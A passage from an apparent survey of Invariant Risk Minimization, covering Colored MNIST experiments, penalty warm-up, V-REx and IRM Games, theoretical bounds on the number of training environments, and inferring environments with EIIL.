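| Digit shape | $\ln 3 = 1.10$ | $\ln 3 = 1.10$ | $\ln 3 = 1.10$ |

A network that uses only colour must use the same logit in both training environments. The best value on the pooled data is 1.73, which is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. The derivatives are +0.087 and −0.087, which sum to zero, but the penalty adds their squares, so they do not cancel. A network that uses shape with a logit of 1.10 has a derivative of zero in both environments.

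Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the two training environments. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs, in per cent, with the standard deviation:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images (oracle) | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
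| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM relies mostly on colour, so its accuracy falls far below chance once the colours reverse. IRM's accuracy is almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher at test. It does not quite match the oracle, a network that never sees colour. IRM's accuracy also falls by about four points between training and test, compared with half a point for the oracle, so it probably still relies somewhat on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the logit, and found that IRM's curves agreed across environments better than ERM's but diverged at extreme logits. They suspect that there were too few examples there to correct the difference.

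The result shows that the penalty can work in a deep network, but the test suits it unusually well. Only the reliability of one obvious feature changes between environments, while the distribution of digits stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching the distribution of features separately for each label could therefore, in principle, solve the task equally well. The DomainBed results showed that IRM's lead on this test also depends on tuning.

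The result is also hard to reproduce exactly. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, rebuilt the dataset and obtained a test accuracy of 62.8% for IRM, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points over ten runs. Training accuracy was lower, at 59.3%. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), a model that does better at test than in training on this task has usually learnt a degenerate rule such as "not colour", which predicts the opposite of what the colour suggests and so becomes more accurate when the colours reverse. This may have inflated the test accuracy of some runs.

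### The warm-up before λ rises

IRMv1 typically learns nothing if the large penalty applies from the first step. For a Colored MNIST network that uses only shape and outputs a logit of $+a$ or $-a$, the derivative in each training environment is $a\,(s(a) - 0.75)$, where $s$ is the sigmoid. This is zero at $a = \ln 3$, the correct answer, but also at $a = 0$, where the network ignores its input. Between these points the squared derivative rises to about 0.004. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$, this adds a barrier of about 800 to the total loss of the two environments, while moving from $a = 0$ to $a = \ln 3$ lowers their summed cross-entropy by only 0.26. A new network starts near $a = 0$, and the barrier keeps it there.

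Researchers therefore begin with a warm-up, training with little or no penalty. The network first learns any feature that predicts the label, which gives the penalty features to select from. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) followed the original experiment in raising the penalty after 190 steps, and chose $\lambda$ from values between 10,000 and 100,000. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the code, reports an attempt to increase the penalty gradually, which found no settings that made training stable. It concludes that the important thing is to start training as ERM.

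Two theoretical results in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) support training with ERM before applying IRMv1. In the model it analyses, training with IRMv1 from scratch suppresses the learning of every feature, however many environments there are. After enough ERM training, IRMv1 strengthens the invariant features and weakens the spurious ones. The better ERM has learnt the invariant features, the more IRMv1 can improve them.

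It is also possible to wait too long. A large network eventually memorises its training examples, including the colour and label noise, and its loss approaches zero in every environment. The derivatives then approach zero too. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* found that ERM, given enough time on Colored MNIST, reduced the IRMv1 penalty in this way even though the penalty wasn't in the loss. The ERM result in the table above may already show the start of memorisation, because ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training, where no rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85%.

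The best time for the increase in those experiments was after about 100 epochs (passes through the training data), when training accuracy began to exceed accuracy on held-out examples from the same environments. This suggests a way to time the increase without test data. But the idea came from inspecting runs on Colored MNIST, and the paper did not test it on another task.

*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) shows how much the timing matters. It compared nine OOD methods that add a penalty to the training loss, testing each with warm-ups of 0 to 250 epochs and five penalty weights. All nine failed at every weight when there was no warm-up. Results with a warm-up varied erratically with its length, and too long a warm-up could lower performance by more than 20 points. Even the best results fell short of a network trained on the robust feature alone,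 although the experimenters had used test performance to decide when to stop each run.

Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps a running record of past gradients, which is out of date once the penalty jumps. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) found that clearing this record at the end of the warm-up improved IRMv1 on Colored MNIST. A low penalty in training does not guarantee success. In tests on Colored MNIST with BIRM, a variant of IRM, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that several methods reduced the IRMv1 penalty about equally in the training environments but differed notably at test.

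### V-REx and IRM Games

Because IRMv1 is difficult to train, researchers have looked for other ways to enforce the principle. V-REx, the method that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* introduced, penalises the variance of the risks across environments:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big)$$

A model that follows colour has a lower risk in environments where colour is more reliable, so a large $\beta$ penalises it heavily. Like IRMv1, V-REx needs environment labels and a warm-up, but it doesn't need a derivative with respect to a dummy classifier. With the settings of the original IRM experiment, V-REx reached 71.5% accuracy in training and 68.7% at test on Colored MNIST, about the same as IRM.

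IRM and V-REx perform differently when the environments differ in more than the reliability of one feature. V-REx did better than IRM in versions of Colored MNIST where the mix of classes, digits or shades also changed. At strong imbalances, IRM never beat chance in a random search over 340 settings, while V-REx did so in only 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the version.

Risks should not be equalised, however, when some environments are noisier than others. In the example with one cause and one effect, the invariant rule has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting $Y$ from the effect $X_2$ alone gives a risk of 1 in both, and it is the only linear rule whose risks are equal. A strong V-REx penalty would therefore select the effect and discard the cause, whereas IRM allows the noise to vary between environments.

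V-REx, IRM and ERM performed about equally on four standard benchmarks when tuned on the training environments. V-REx remains in use partly because it is simple. In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) treat views, shopping-cart additions and purchases as separate environments for a product recommendation system. They chose V-REx's variance penalty over IRMv1 because they considered it more stable and efficient to optimise. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* adds the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties and adjusts their weights during training, which gave better solutions than an exhaustive search over fixed weights.

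IRM Games, the method of Ahuja and colleagues, drops the penalty. Each environment gets its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of them all. Training is a game in which the environments take turns adjusting their own classifiers to lower their own risk. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when no environment can lower its risk by changing only its own classifier.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this game correspond exactly to the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. The main step is short. With the other classifiers held fixed, an environment can turn the average into any classifier $v$ it likes by choosing

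$$w^e = |\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|\, v - \sum_{q \ne e} w^q$$

If an environment cannot lower its risk by changing its own classifier, then no $v$ gives it a lower risk than the current average. At an equilibrium this holds for every environment, which is the definition of an invariant predictor. The argument does not require linear classifiers.

However, no known procedure is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in such games. On a coloured version of Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), training accuracy swung between about 88% and 75% as one environment's classifier pulled the average towards colour and the other's pushed it back. Ahuja and colleagues stop training when accuracy falls below a threshold, which they set by looking at the accuracy curve. This rule works only because they already know that the model relies on colour when training accuracy is high.

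On Colored MNIST, the game reached 59.9% test accuracy with a fixed representation and 49.1% with a learnt one, against 62.8% for the paper's own run of IRM. The game's results varied less between runs, with standard deviations of about 3 points compared with almost 10 for IRM. On the coloured clothes, the game with a learnt representation reached 70.2% and IRM 55.3%.

### Questions that the 2019 paper left open

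Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that IRMv1 is non-convex, so it can have several local minima, and where training ends depends on where it starts. For linear models with squared loss, the condition $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ describes an ellipsoid for each environment, and the invariant predictors lie where all the ellipsoids meet. In the example with one cause and one effect, they meet at the two solutions found earlier, the correct rule and the constant zero, and the penalty is zero at both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that standard optimisers sometimes get stuck in local minima of IRMv1, and its own calculations enumerate the candidate solutions instead.

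The other open question is whether it is enough to test only linear classifiers. IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the output would help, while the IRM principle allows any classifier on top of the features. A network can therefore have no penalty even though the best classifier of a more flexible kind would differ between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a representation that is always zero, which has no penalty but is not invariant if the average of $Y$ is not zero. They expected the training risk to rule out such cases in general, but asked whether some non-invariant predictors might still have both a low risk and a low penalty, and later work found that some do.

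Arjovsky et al. also left open how to build a penalty for non-linear classifiers, although their plots for Colored MNIST suggested that one was needed. They could not find a condition on the environments that would extend their guarantee for new environments beyond linear models.

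## What environment labels supply and how many environments are needed

IRMv1's penalty has an effect only because the method computes a separate derivative for each environment. The example with one cause and one effect shows the result of mixing the two datasets.

### Why pooling hides the evidence

In that example, ERM on the pooled data gives a weight of 1/16 to the cause $X_1$ and 15/16 to the effect $X_2$. For this pooled rule, the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is

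$$\frac{450 - 30\sigma^2}{256}$$

| Data | Derivative | Squared derivative |
|---|---|---|
| First environment ($\sigma^2 = 10$) | +0.586 | 0.343 |
| Second environment ($\sigma^2 = 20$) | −0.586 | 0.343 |
| Both pooled | 0 | 0 |

The pooled rule's predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. When the environments are kept separate, the penalty squares each discrepancy before summing, so the two cannot cancel. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$ the penalty is about 6,900, whereas the invariant rule's two risks sum to 30, so IRMv1 selects the invariant rule. On pooled data the discrepancies cancel and the penalty is zero, so IRMv1 selects the pooled rule, which has a mean squared error of 0.94 against 15 for the invariant rule.

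The cancellation would occur with any numbers, because rescaling the ERM solution cannot lower the pooled loss. The derivative of the pooled loss with respect to that scaling is therefore always zero, and IRMv1 with a single environment gives the same model as ERM for any value of $\lambda$. Some later methods try to infer the environments from the data, but IRMv1 needs the environment labels as input.

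### Random and badly chosen splits

The labels also have to record a real difference. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so the derivative of the pooled rule is zero in each half, apart from sampling noise (about 0.1 with 10,000 examples per half). Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can produce very different environments but may add spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that IRM is meant to find.

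Suppose someone has only the data with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and makes two environments out of them. One way is to put the half of the examples in which some variable is closest to zero into one environment and the rest into the other. The table gives the best linear weights in each of the two environments, with the original split by source for comparison:

| How the data are split | $X_1$ alone | $X_2$ alone | $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | IRM's solution |
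|---|---|---|---|---|
| By source ($\sigma^2$ = 10 or 20) | 1 and 1 | 0.95 and 0.98 | (0.09, 0.91) and (0.05, 0.95) | $X_1$ |
| At random | 1 and 1 | 0.95 and 0.95 | (0.09, 0.91) in both | Same as ERM |
| By the size of $X_1$ | 1 and 1 | 0.92 and 0.97 | (0.09, 0.91) in both | Same as ERM |
| By the size of $X_2$ | 0.31 and 1.29 | 0.95 and 0.95 | (0.09, 0.91) in both | Same as ERM |
| By the size of $Y$ | 0.25 and 1.30 | 0.74 and 0.97 | (0.07, 0.71) and (0.09, 0.93) | Zero for every input |

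Splitting the data into environments by the label $Y$ leaves no invariant linear rule except the useless one. Splitting by $X_2$, an effect of the label, reverses the roles of cause and effect, so the cause looks unstable and the effect looks stable.

The split by $X_1$ is more surprising, because IRM still returns the ERM rule even though each variable on its own behaves as it should. When a split depends only on the inputs, the environment label adds no information about $Y$ beyond what the inputs already give, so the best prediction from all the inputs is the same in every environment. That prediction meets IRM's constraint and has the lowest risk, so IRM selects it if the model can represent it. A useful environment label therefore has to carry information that the inputs lack, such as where a picture came from. This is a problem for NICO, because its contexts are mostly visible in the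 pictures.

Peters and colleagues show that, in invariant causal prediction, adding suitable environments can shrink the set of candidate rules that pass the test but never enlarge it. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small two-variable examples in which two environments leave two candidates, the first variable alone or both variables together. A third environment rules out using both.

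### The 2019 theorem for linear models

How many environments does it take to rule out every wrong candidate? Arjovsky and colleagues answer this for linear models. They assume that

$$Y = \theta^\top Z_1 + N, \qquad X = S(Z_1, Z_2)$$

where the noise $N$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The model sees only $X$, which consists of $d$ numbers that mix the stable variables $Z_1$ with other variables $Z_2$. These others may be related to $Z_1$ and to the noise in any way, and the relation may change between environments. Some linear map must be able to recover $Z_1$ from $X$.

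Take a linear representation $\Phi$ of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ of the $d$ dimensions. The theorem states that a predictor built on $\Phi$ is invariant across all environments if and only if it is invariant across the training environments, as long as these lie in "linear general position". This condition has two parts. The number of training environments must satisfy

$$|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}| > d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

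and for every non-zero vector $x$,

$$\dim \operatorname{span}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[X^e X^{e\top}\big]x - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e N^e\big]\Big\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} > d - r$$

The first part concerns the number of environments and the second their diversity. Duplicating an existing environment increases the number but does not enlarge the span.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a wrong rule passes the test in every training environment, and let $x$ be the difference between its weights and the correct ones. The vector in braces describes how the rule's errors in environment $e$ vary with each feature. Because the rule is optimal for $\Phi$ in that environment, $\Phi$ must map this vector to zero. A representation of rank $r$ maps only $d - r$ dimensions to zero, but under the diversity condition the vectors from the training environments span more than $d - r$ dimensions.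 Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, given enough environments, almost every choice of feature covariances meets the diversity condition.

The number of environments grows with the number of features:

| Features $d$ | Dimensions kept $r$ | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,091 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 503 |

A representation that keeps more dimensions needs fewer environments, but it can keep many dimensions only if many of them are stable. The requirement would be impractical for raw pixels, since a linear representation that keeps 10 dimensions of a 224 by 224 colour image would need more than 165,000 environments.

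Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. In the example with one cause and one effect, which has two features, two environments are enough to find the right rule, although the theorem requires four. Their synthetic experiment has 20 features and only three environments, and IRMv1 still came close to the causal weights. They suspect that in such problems no representation can match even two environments unless it captures the causal relation. The theorem gives a sufficient number of environments, so it doesn't establish what happens with fewer.

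### A threshold for classification

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for a simple model of classification. In each environment $e$, nature draws a label $y$, which is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise, and then two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

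The $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ have a mean and variance that depend on the environment, so they represent the background. The model receives only $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ never maps two different sets of features to the same $x$. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, so the number of environments is the only limit. The goal is the optimal invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses only $z_c$.

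For linear $f$ and a linear representation $\Phi(x) = Az_c + Bz_e$, they prove two statements:

1. If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every representation that meets IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier has $B = 0$. It ignores the environmental features completely.
2. If $E \le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation with $\operatorname{rank}(B) = d_e + 1 - E$ meets the constraint. Its risk is strictly lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor, both in logistic loss and in share of mistakes.

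The optimal invariant predictor is the solution to the IRM problem if and only if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, even a perfect optimiser will find a predictor that uses the background.

The second proof looks for a direction $p$ along which the unstable features happen to agree. It needs $p^\top\mu_e = \sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ in every environment, for one fixed number $\tilde\mu$. That is $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, so a solution exists when $E \le d_e$ and the means are independent. For a Gaussian feature with mean $\pm m$ and variance $s^2$, the best weight is $2m/s^2$. Along $p$ this is $2\tilde\mu$, which does not depend on the environment. (When $E < d_e$, the construction adds further directions to reach the stated rank, but the classifier gives them zero weight.)

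Two background cues are enough to show the effect. Suppose that each has a noise variance of 1 and that the table gives their average values in pictures of cows, with the opposite values for camels:

| Environment | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Sum | Best weight for cue 1 | Best weight for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

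Across the first two environments, each cue is unstable but their sum is perfectly stable. A classifier that uses the sum has an error rate of 1.7% in both environments, but 98.3% if both cues reverse at test time. Adding the third environment makes the sum unstable too, and no other weighted combination of the two cues is stable across all three.

The first proof generalises this. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, invariance requires $B\mu_e$ to be the same in every environment. Once the differences between the means span all $d_e$ dimensions, $B$ must be zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the argument to unequal variances.

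A predictor below the threshold could in principle use the environmental features only slightly. A further theorem shows that it can do much worse. When $E \le d_e$ and the means are independent, some predictor uses only environmental features, meets IRM's constraint and makes fewer mistakes than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \quad\text{and}\quad 2\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \ge \left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|$$

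The proof uses the same direction $p$ and drops the invariant features. The first condition is that the signal along $p$ is stronger, relative to its noise, than the invariant signal. The second holds easily unless one class is much more common than the other. In simulations, the first condition typically held until there were about $d_e - d_c$ environments, which is nearly $d_e$ when most features are environmental.

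Rosenfeld and colleagues also checked the threshold by training on simulated data with three invariant and six environmental features. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM when the environmental correlations reversed. With seven or more, it did far better, and in some runs it found the invariant solution with six. But training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully.

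This threshold is somewhat lower than the one in the 2019 theorem. With 10 invariant and 100 environmental features, the 2019 theorem requires 112 environments and the new one 101. More importantly, the new threshold is also a lower bound on the number of environments needed. This may explain why Colored MNIST is so favourable to IRM. The digits have in effect one spurious feature, their colour, so two environments are just enough. The backgrounds of photographs can vary in many more ways.

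### The result for nonlinear models

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion, although it concerns the penalised form of IRM rather than the exact constraint. In the simplified version of their theorem, every environmental variance is 1. For any $\varepsilon > 1$, let

$$p_\varepsilon = \exp\left\{-\tfrac{1}{8}\,d_e \min\big(\varepsilon-1,\ (\varepsilon-1)^2\big)\right\}$$

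Then there is a representation which, combined with the classifier that ERM would learn, has these properties:

1. Its average penalty is at most of the order of $p_\varepsilon^2\,(c_\varepsilon d_e + \overline{\|\mu\|^2})$, where $c_\varepsilon$ depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $\overline{\|\mu\|^2}$ is the average squared length of the environmental means.
2. It makes the same predictions as the optimal invariant predictor on at least a share $1 - p_\varepsilon$ of the training data, and the same as ERM on the rest.
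3. If the mean of a test environment is at least $(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$ in training, for some $\delta > 0$, it makes the same predictions as ERM on at least a share $1 - q$ of the test data, where $q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}e^{-\delta^2}$.
4. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough at test, its error rate exceeds $0.975 - q$.

"Strongly enough" has an exact meaning. The test mean must be $-\sum_e \alpha_e\mu_e$ for coefficients that satisfy

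$$\sum_e \alpha_e\|\mu_e\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2 + |\beta_0|/2 + \sigma_{\text{ERM}}}{1-g}$$

Here $\beta_0 = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, and $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of the ERM classifier's output for a given label. The number $g$, between 0 and 1, bounds how far ERM's weights on the environmental features fall short of the best ones in any training environment. This fourth statement assumes that such a bound exists, which means that the training environments are fairly similar.

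The proof constructs the representation explicitly. In many dimensions, nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon d_e}$ around each $\mu_e$ and each $-\mu_e$. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them. Almost no training data fall outside, so the penalty is nearly the same as for a representation that always outputs only the invariant features. Data from a sufficiently distant test environment fall almost entirely outside, where the model is ERM. With 1,000 environmental features and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the share $p_\varepsilon$ is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, so no realistic training set would contain even one example outside the balls. With ten training environments and $\delta = 3$, $q$ is about 0.05%.

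The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it, and a network would have to learn a rather strange switch to behave this way. Any method, not just IRM, that evaluates a model only by its behaviour on the training data would have trouble telling this predictor from the invariant one, and Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and other alternatives. They conclude that IRM can guarantee success only when the training environments roughly cover the possible test environments, and in that case they would expect ERM to do well too. A guarantee for less similar environments would need some restriction on what the network can learn.

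### Methods that need fewer environments

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) proposes an algorithm called ISR-Mean that does better than IRM for the linear model. ISR-Mean computes the average input for one class in each environment, uses the differences between these averages to separate the invariant features from the rest, and then runs ERM on the invariant features. This avoids IRM's difficult optimisation, but exposing $d_e$ environmental features still takes at least $d_e + 1$ environments, because $E$ averages can differ in at most $E - 1$ directions.

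Covariances contain much more information than averages. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, use them to reduce the number of environments from linear to logarithmic in the number of spurious features. They keep the data model of Rosenfeld and colleagues but let the covariance of the spurious features vary randomly between environments, rather than only its overall size. Their algorithm works in rounds:

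1. Take a small group of environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the largest set of feature combinations whose covariance, given the label, is the same throughout the group.
3. Discard everything else and repeat until only as many dimensions remain as there are invariant features.

Each round removes a constant fraction of the dimensions. If it removes half, removing 1,000 spurious features takes about ten rounds. Using fresh environments in each round matters because a combination of spurious features that looks stable in one group of environments is unlikely to look stable in the next.

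The extra variation does not help ERM or IRM. Chen and colleagues prove that when there are no more environments than spurious features, IRM can still accept a predictor that uses only spurious features. Under similar conditions, any linear classifier that reaches a modest training accuracy, as ERM normally would, is wrong at least half the time when the means of the spurious features reverse.

To achieve this improvement, the algorithm must know the number of invariant features, and the guarantee assumes unlimited data. The invariant features must also have the same distribution given the label in every environment. In the example with one cause and one effect, this criterion keeps the effect and discards the cause. Chen and colleagues mention an even simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but they describe it as extremely brittle and dependent on the exact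 data model.

### How different the environments have to be

The theorems specify how many environments are needed but give little guidance on how different they must be in practice. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied this difference on Colored MNIST. They kept the average rate at which colour disagreed with the label at 20% of training images and changed only the gap between the two environments' rates. A gap of 0.1, for example, means disagreement rates of 15% and 25%.

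With no gap, nothing in the data distinguishes colour from a stable feature. IRMv1 did better than ERM at any nonzero gap, and better than chance from a gap of 0.05. Its test accuracy rose with the gap and eventually came close to the 70.6% of a network trained on greyscale images.

The size of the penalty explains much of this. For a network that uses only colour and has the best logit for the pooled data, the derivatives in the two environments are $\pm 0.69$ times the gap. The penalty depends on their squares, so it is 16 times smaller at a gap of 0.05 than at 0.2. A small gap is also harder to distinguish from sampling noise.

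More environments did not help when they covered the same range of disagreement rates. Choe and colleagues spread 2, 3, 5 or 10 environments evenly between rates of 10% and 30%, and IRMv1's test accuracy was 70.1%, 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.4%. They suspect the slight, non-significant decline came from the smaller average gap between environments. Since colour is the only spurious feature, the environments in the middle expose no new ones.

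In another test, the two environments had different amounts of label noise, so shape, the stable feature, was no longer quite stable. With colour disagreement at 20% and 10%, IRMv1 reached 70.4% accuracy when label noise differed by 5 points, compared with 66.2% when it was equal. At a difference of 10 points, shape was as unstable as colour and accuracy fell to about 50%. Beyond that, IRMv1 relied more on colour and approached ERM's low test accuracy. IRMv1 therefore favours whichever feature's relationship with the label varies less between the environments, even if that feature is the spurious one.

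Several other variations show how far the result extends:

| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | Trained without the spurious cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour weaker than shape | 61.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| No label noise | 92.7 | 91.0 | 97.9 |
| Five classes | 41.0 | 62.0 | 71.7 |
| Ten classes | 39.2 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Film reviews with telltale punctuation | 30.4 | 61.4 | 61.5 |

The figures are test accuracies in per cent. IRMv1 falls further behind the greyscale network as the number of classes grows. It is less accurate than ERM only when there is no label noise, perhaps because shape is then so reliable that the small difference in colour doesn't matter. The result for film reviews is probably optimistic, because Choe and colleagues chose the settings using test data that included the reversed environment.

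Newer experiments on text support this. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three datasets in three ways, then trained linear classifiers on features from a fixed language model. When the shortcut reversed at test, IRMv1 beat ERM by 7 to 58 points in all nine combinations, but it scored 2 to 12 points below ERM on familiar data. IRMv1 performed the same as ERM when the two environments were identical, and a small difference between them was often enough for its classifier to start relying less on the shortcut. Two environments sufficed even though the classifier used 768 features, presumably because the environments differed mainly in one planted shortcut.

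The method also worked with a correlation already present in a set of short biographies, where gender predicts profession. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one environment, 80% in the other and none at test. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRMv1. But they built these environments to expose the gender cue. They cite an earlier study of natural language inference in which IRM helped little when text genres served as environments, and more when the environments differed in a known bias.

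Training on similar environments can also increase error in regression. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* trained models on pairs of synthetic environments that differed in one parameter. The parameter was fixed at 0.2 in the first environment. As its value in the second fell from 2 to 1 to 0.6, IRMv1's error in one set of results rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 to 1.4. The paper's proposed variants of IRMv1 had lower errors, but these also rose as the environments became more similar.

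Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, put the trade-off between number and diversity into a formula. They measure diversity by $\gamma$, the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. Otherwise, in a linear Gaussian model with $d$ features, of which $k$ are invariant, recovery becomes possible at a sample size per environment of about

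$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each one, while doubling their diversity cuts it to a quarter. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones. The formula still applies only when there are more environments than spurious features, the same condition as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. This is because it assumes that the differences between environments cover every spurious direction, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments can cover at most $|\mathcal{E}| - 1$ directions.

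Even when the data contain enough information to identify the invariant feature, finding it may take too much computation. Assuming that a related search problem is hard, Zhou and colleagues construct cases with just two environments in which an exhaustive search would find the feature from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can. Like the NP-hardness result of Gu and colleagues, this result concerns the worst case, and ordinary datasets may be easier.

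## Training without environment labels

Many datasets don't record where each example came from, and IRMv1 gives the same model as ERM on pooled data. Researchers have tried to recover the missing environment labels from a first model's mistakes, or from side information such as dates and places. One method uses the class labels instead.

### Inferring environments from a biased model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, build environments from the errors of a model that has learnt the spurious feature. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

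1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ by ERM on the pooled data.
2. Freeze it and look for the split of the training data that makes its IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on that split, using IRM or another method that needs environments.

In the second step, every example $i$ has an adjustable probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. Gradient ascent changes these probabilities to maximise

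$$\sum_{e} \Big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w \cdot \tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big\|$$

The result on Colored MNIST can be calculated by hand. Suppose the reference model uses only colour, with a logit of 1.73, the best value for the pooled data. An image whose colour agrees with its label then contributes −0.26 to the derivative, and an image whose colour disagrees contributes +1.47. These contributions cancel over the pooled data. The penalty is largest when all the negative contributions are in one environment and all the positive ones are in the other, so EIIL separates the images by whether colour agrees with the label. The average derivatives in the two environments are then −0.26 and +1.47, compared with ±0.087 in the dataset's original environments.

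Colour is now always right in one environment and always wrong in the other. Shape is still right 75% of the time in both, because the errors of shape and colour are independent. This gives IRM a much clearer signal to reject colour than before. In Creager and colleagues' experiment, EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, against 13.8% for ERM and 65.5% for IRM with the original environment labels. EIIL's lead over IRM is small, given that both figures have a spread of more than two points.

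The split EIIL chooses depends on its use of the gradient penalty. Putting every image with label 1 in one environment and every image with label 0 in the other would violate IRM's exact constraint as badly as possible, since each colour would predict label 1 in the first environment and label 0 in the second. But the colour model's gradient penalty is zero under this split, so EIIL does not choose it.

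### When the reference model relies on shape

EIIL makes whatever the reference model has learnt look unstable. If that is the stable feature, the method does harm. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise, the share of labels flipped at random. With little noise, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so ERM learns shape. The table shows the idealised case in which the reference model uses a single feature:

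| Environments | Label noise | Colour matches label | Shape matches label | IRM keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the dataset | 25% | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% | Shape |
| Inferred from a colour model | 25% | 100% and 0% | 75% and 75% | Shape |
| Inferred from a shape model | 5% | 85% and 85% | 100% and 0% | Colour |

In line with this, EIIL matched or beat IRM in experiments when the noise was above 20%. Between 10% and 20% it performed between IRM and ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. EIIL worked at every noise level with a hand-coded colour model as the reference, but writing such a model requires knowing the spurious feature in advance.

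EIIL also helped on Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images in which land birds mostly appear on land backgrounds and waterbirds on water. It raised worst-group accuracy, the usual measure, from ERM's 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies worst. The result supports the inferred environments more than IRM, because the last step used group DRO, which minimises the risk of the worst group. The inference also worked better when the reference model was only partly trained. Creager and colleagues suspect that this is because networks learn easy cues such as background colour first. They suggest choosing how long to train the reference model with validation data that contain the kind of shift expected at test.

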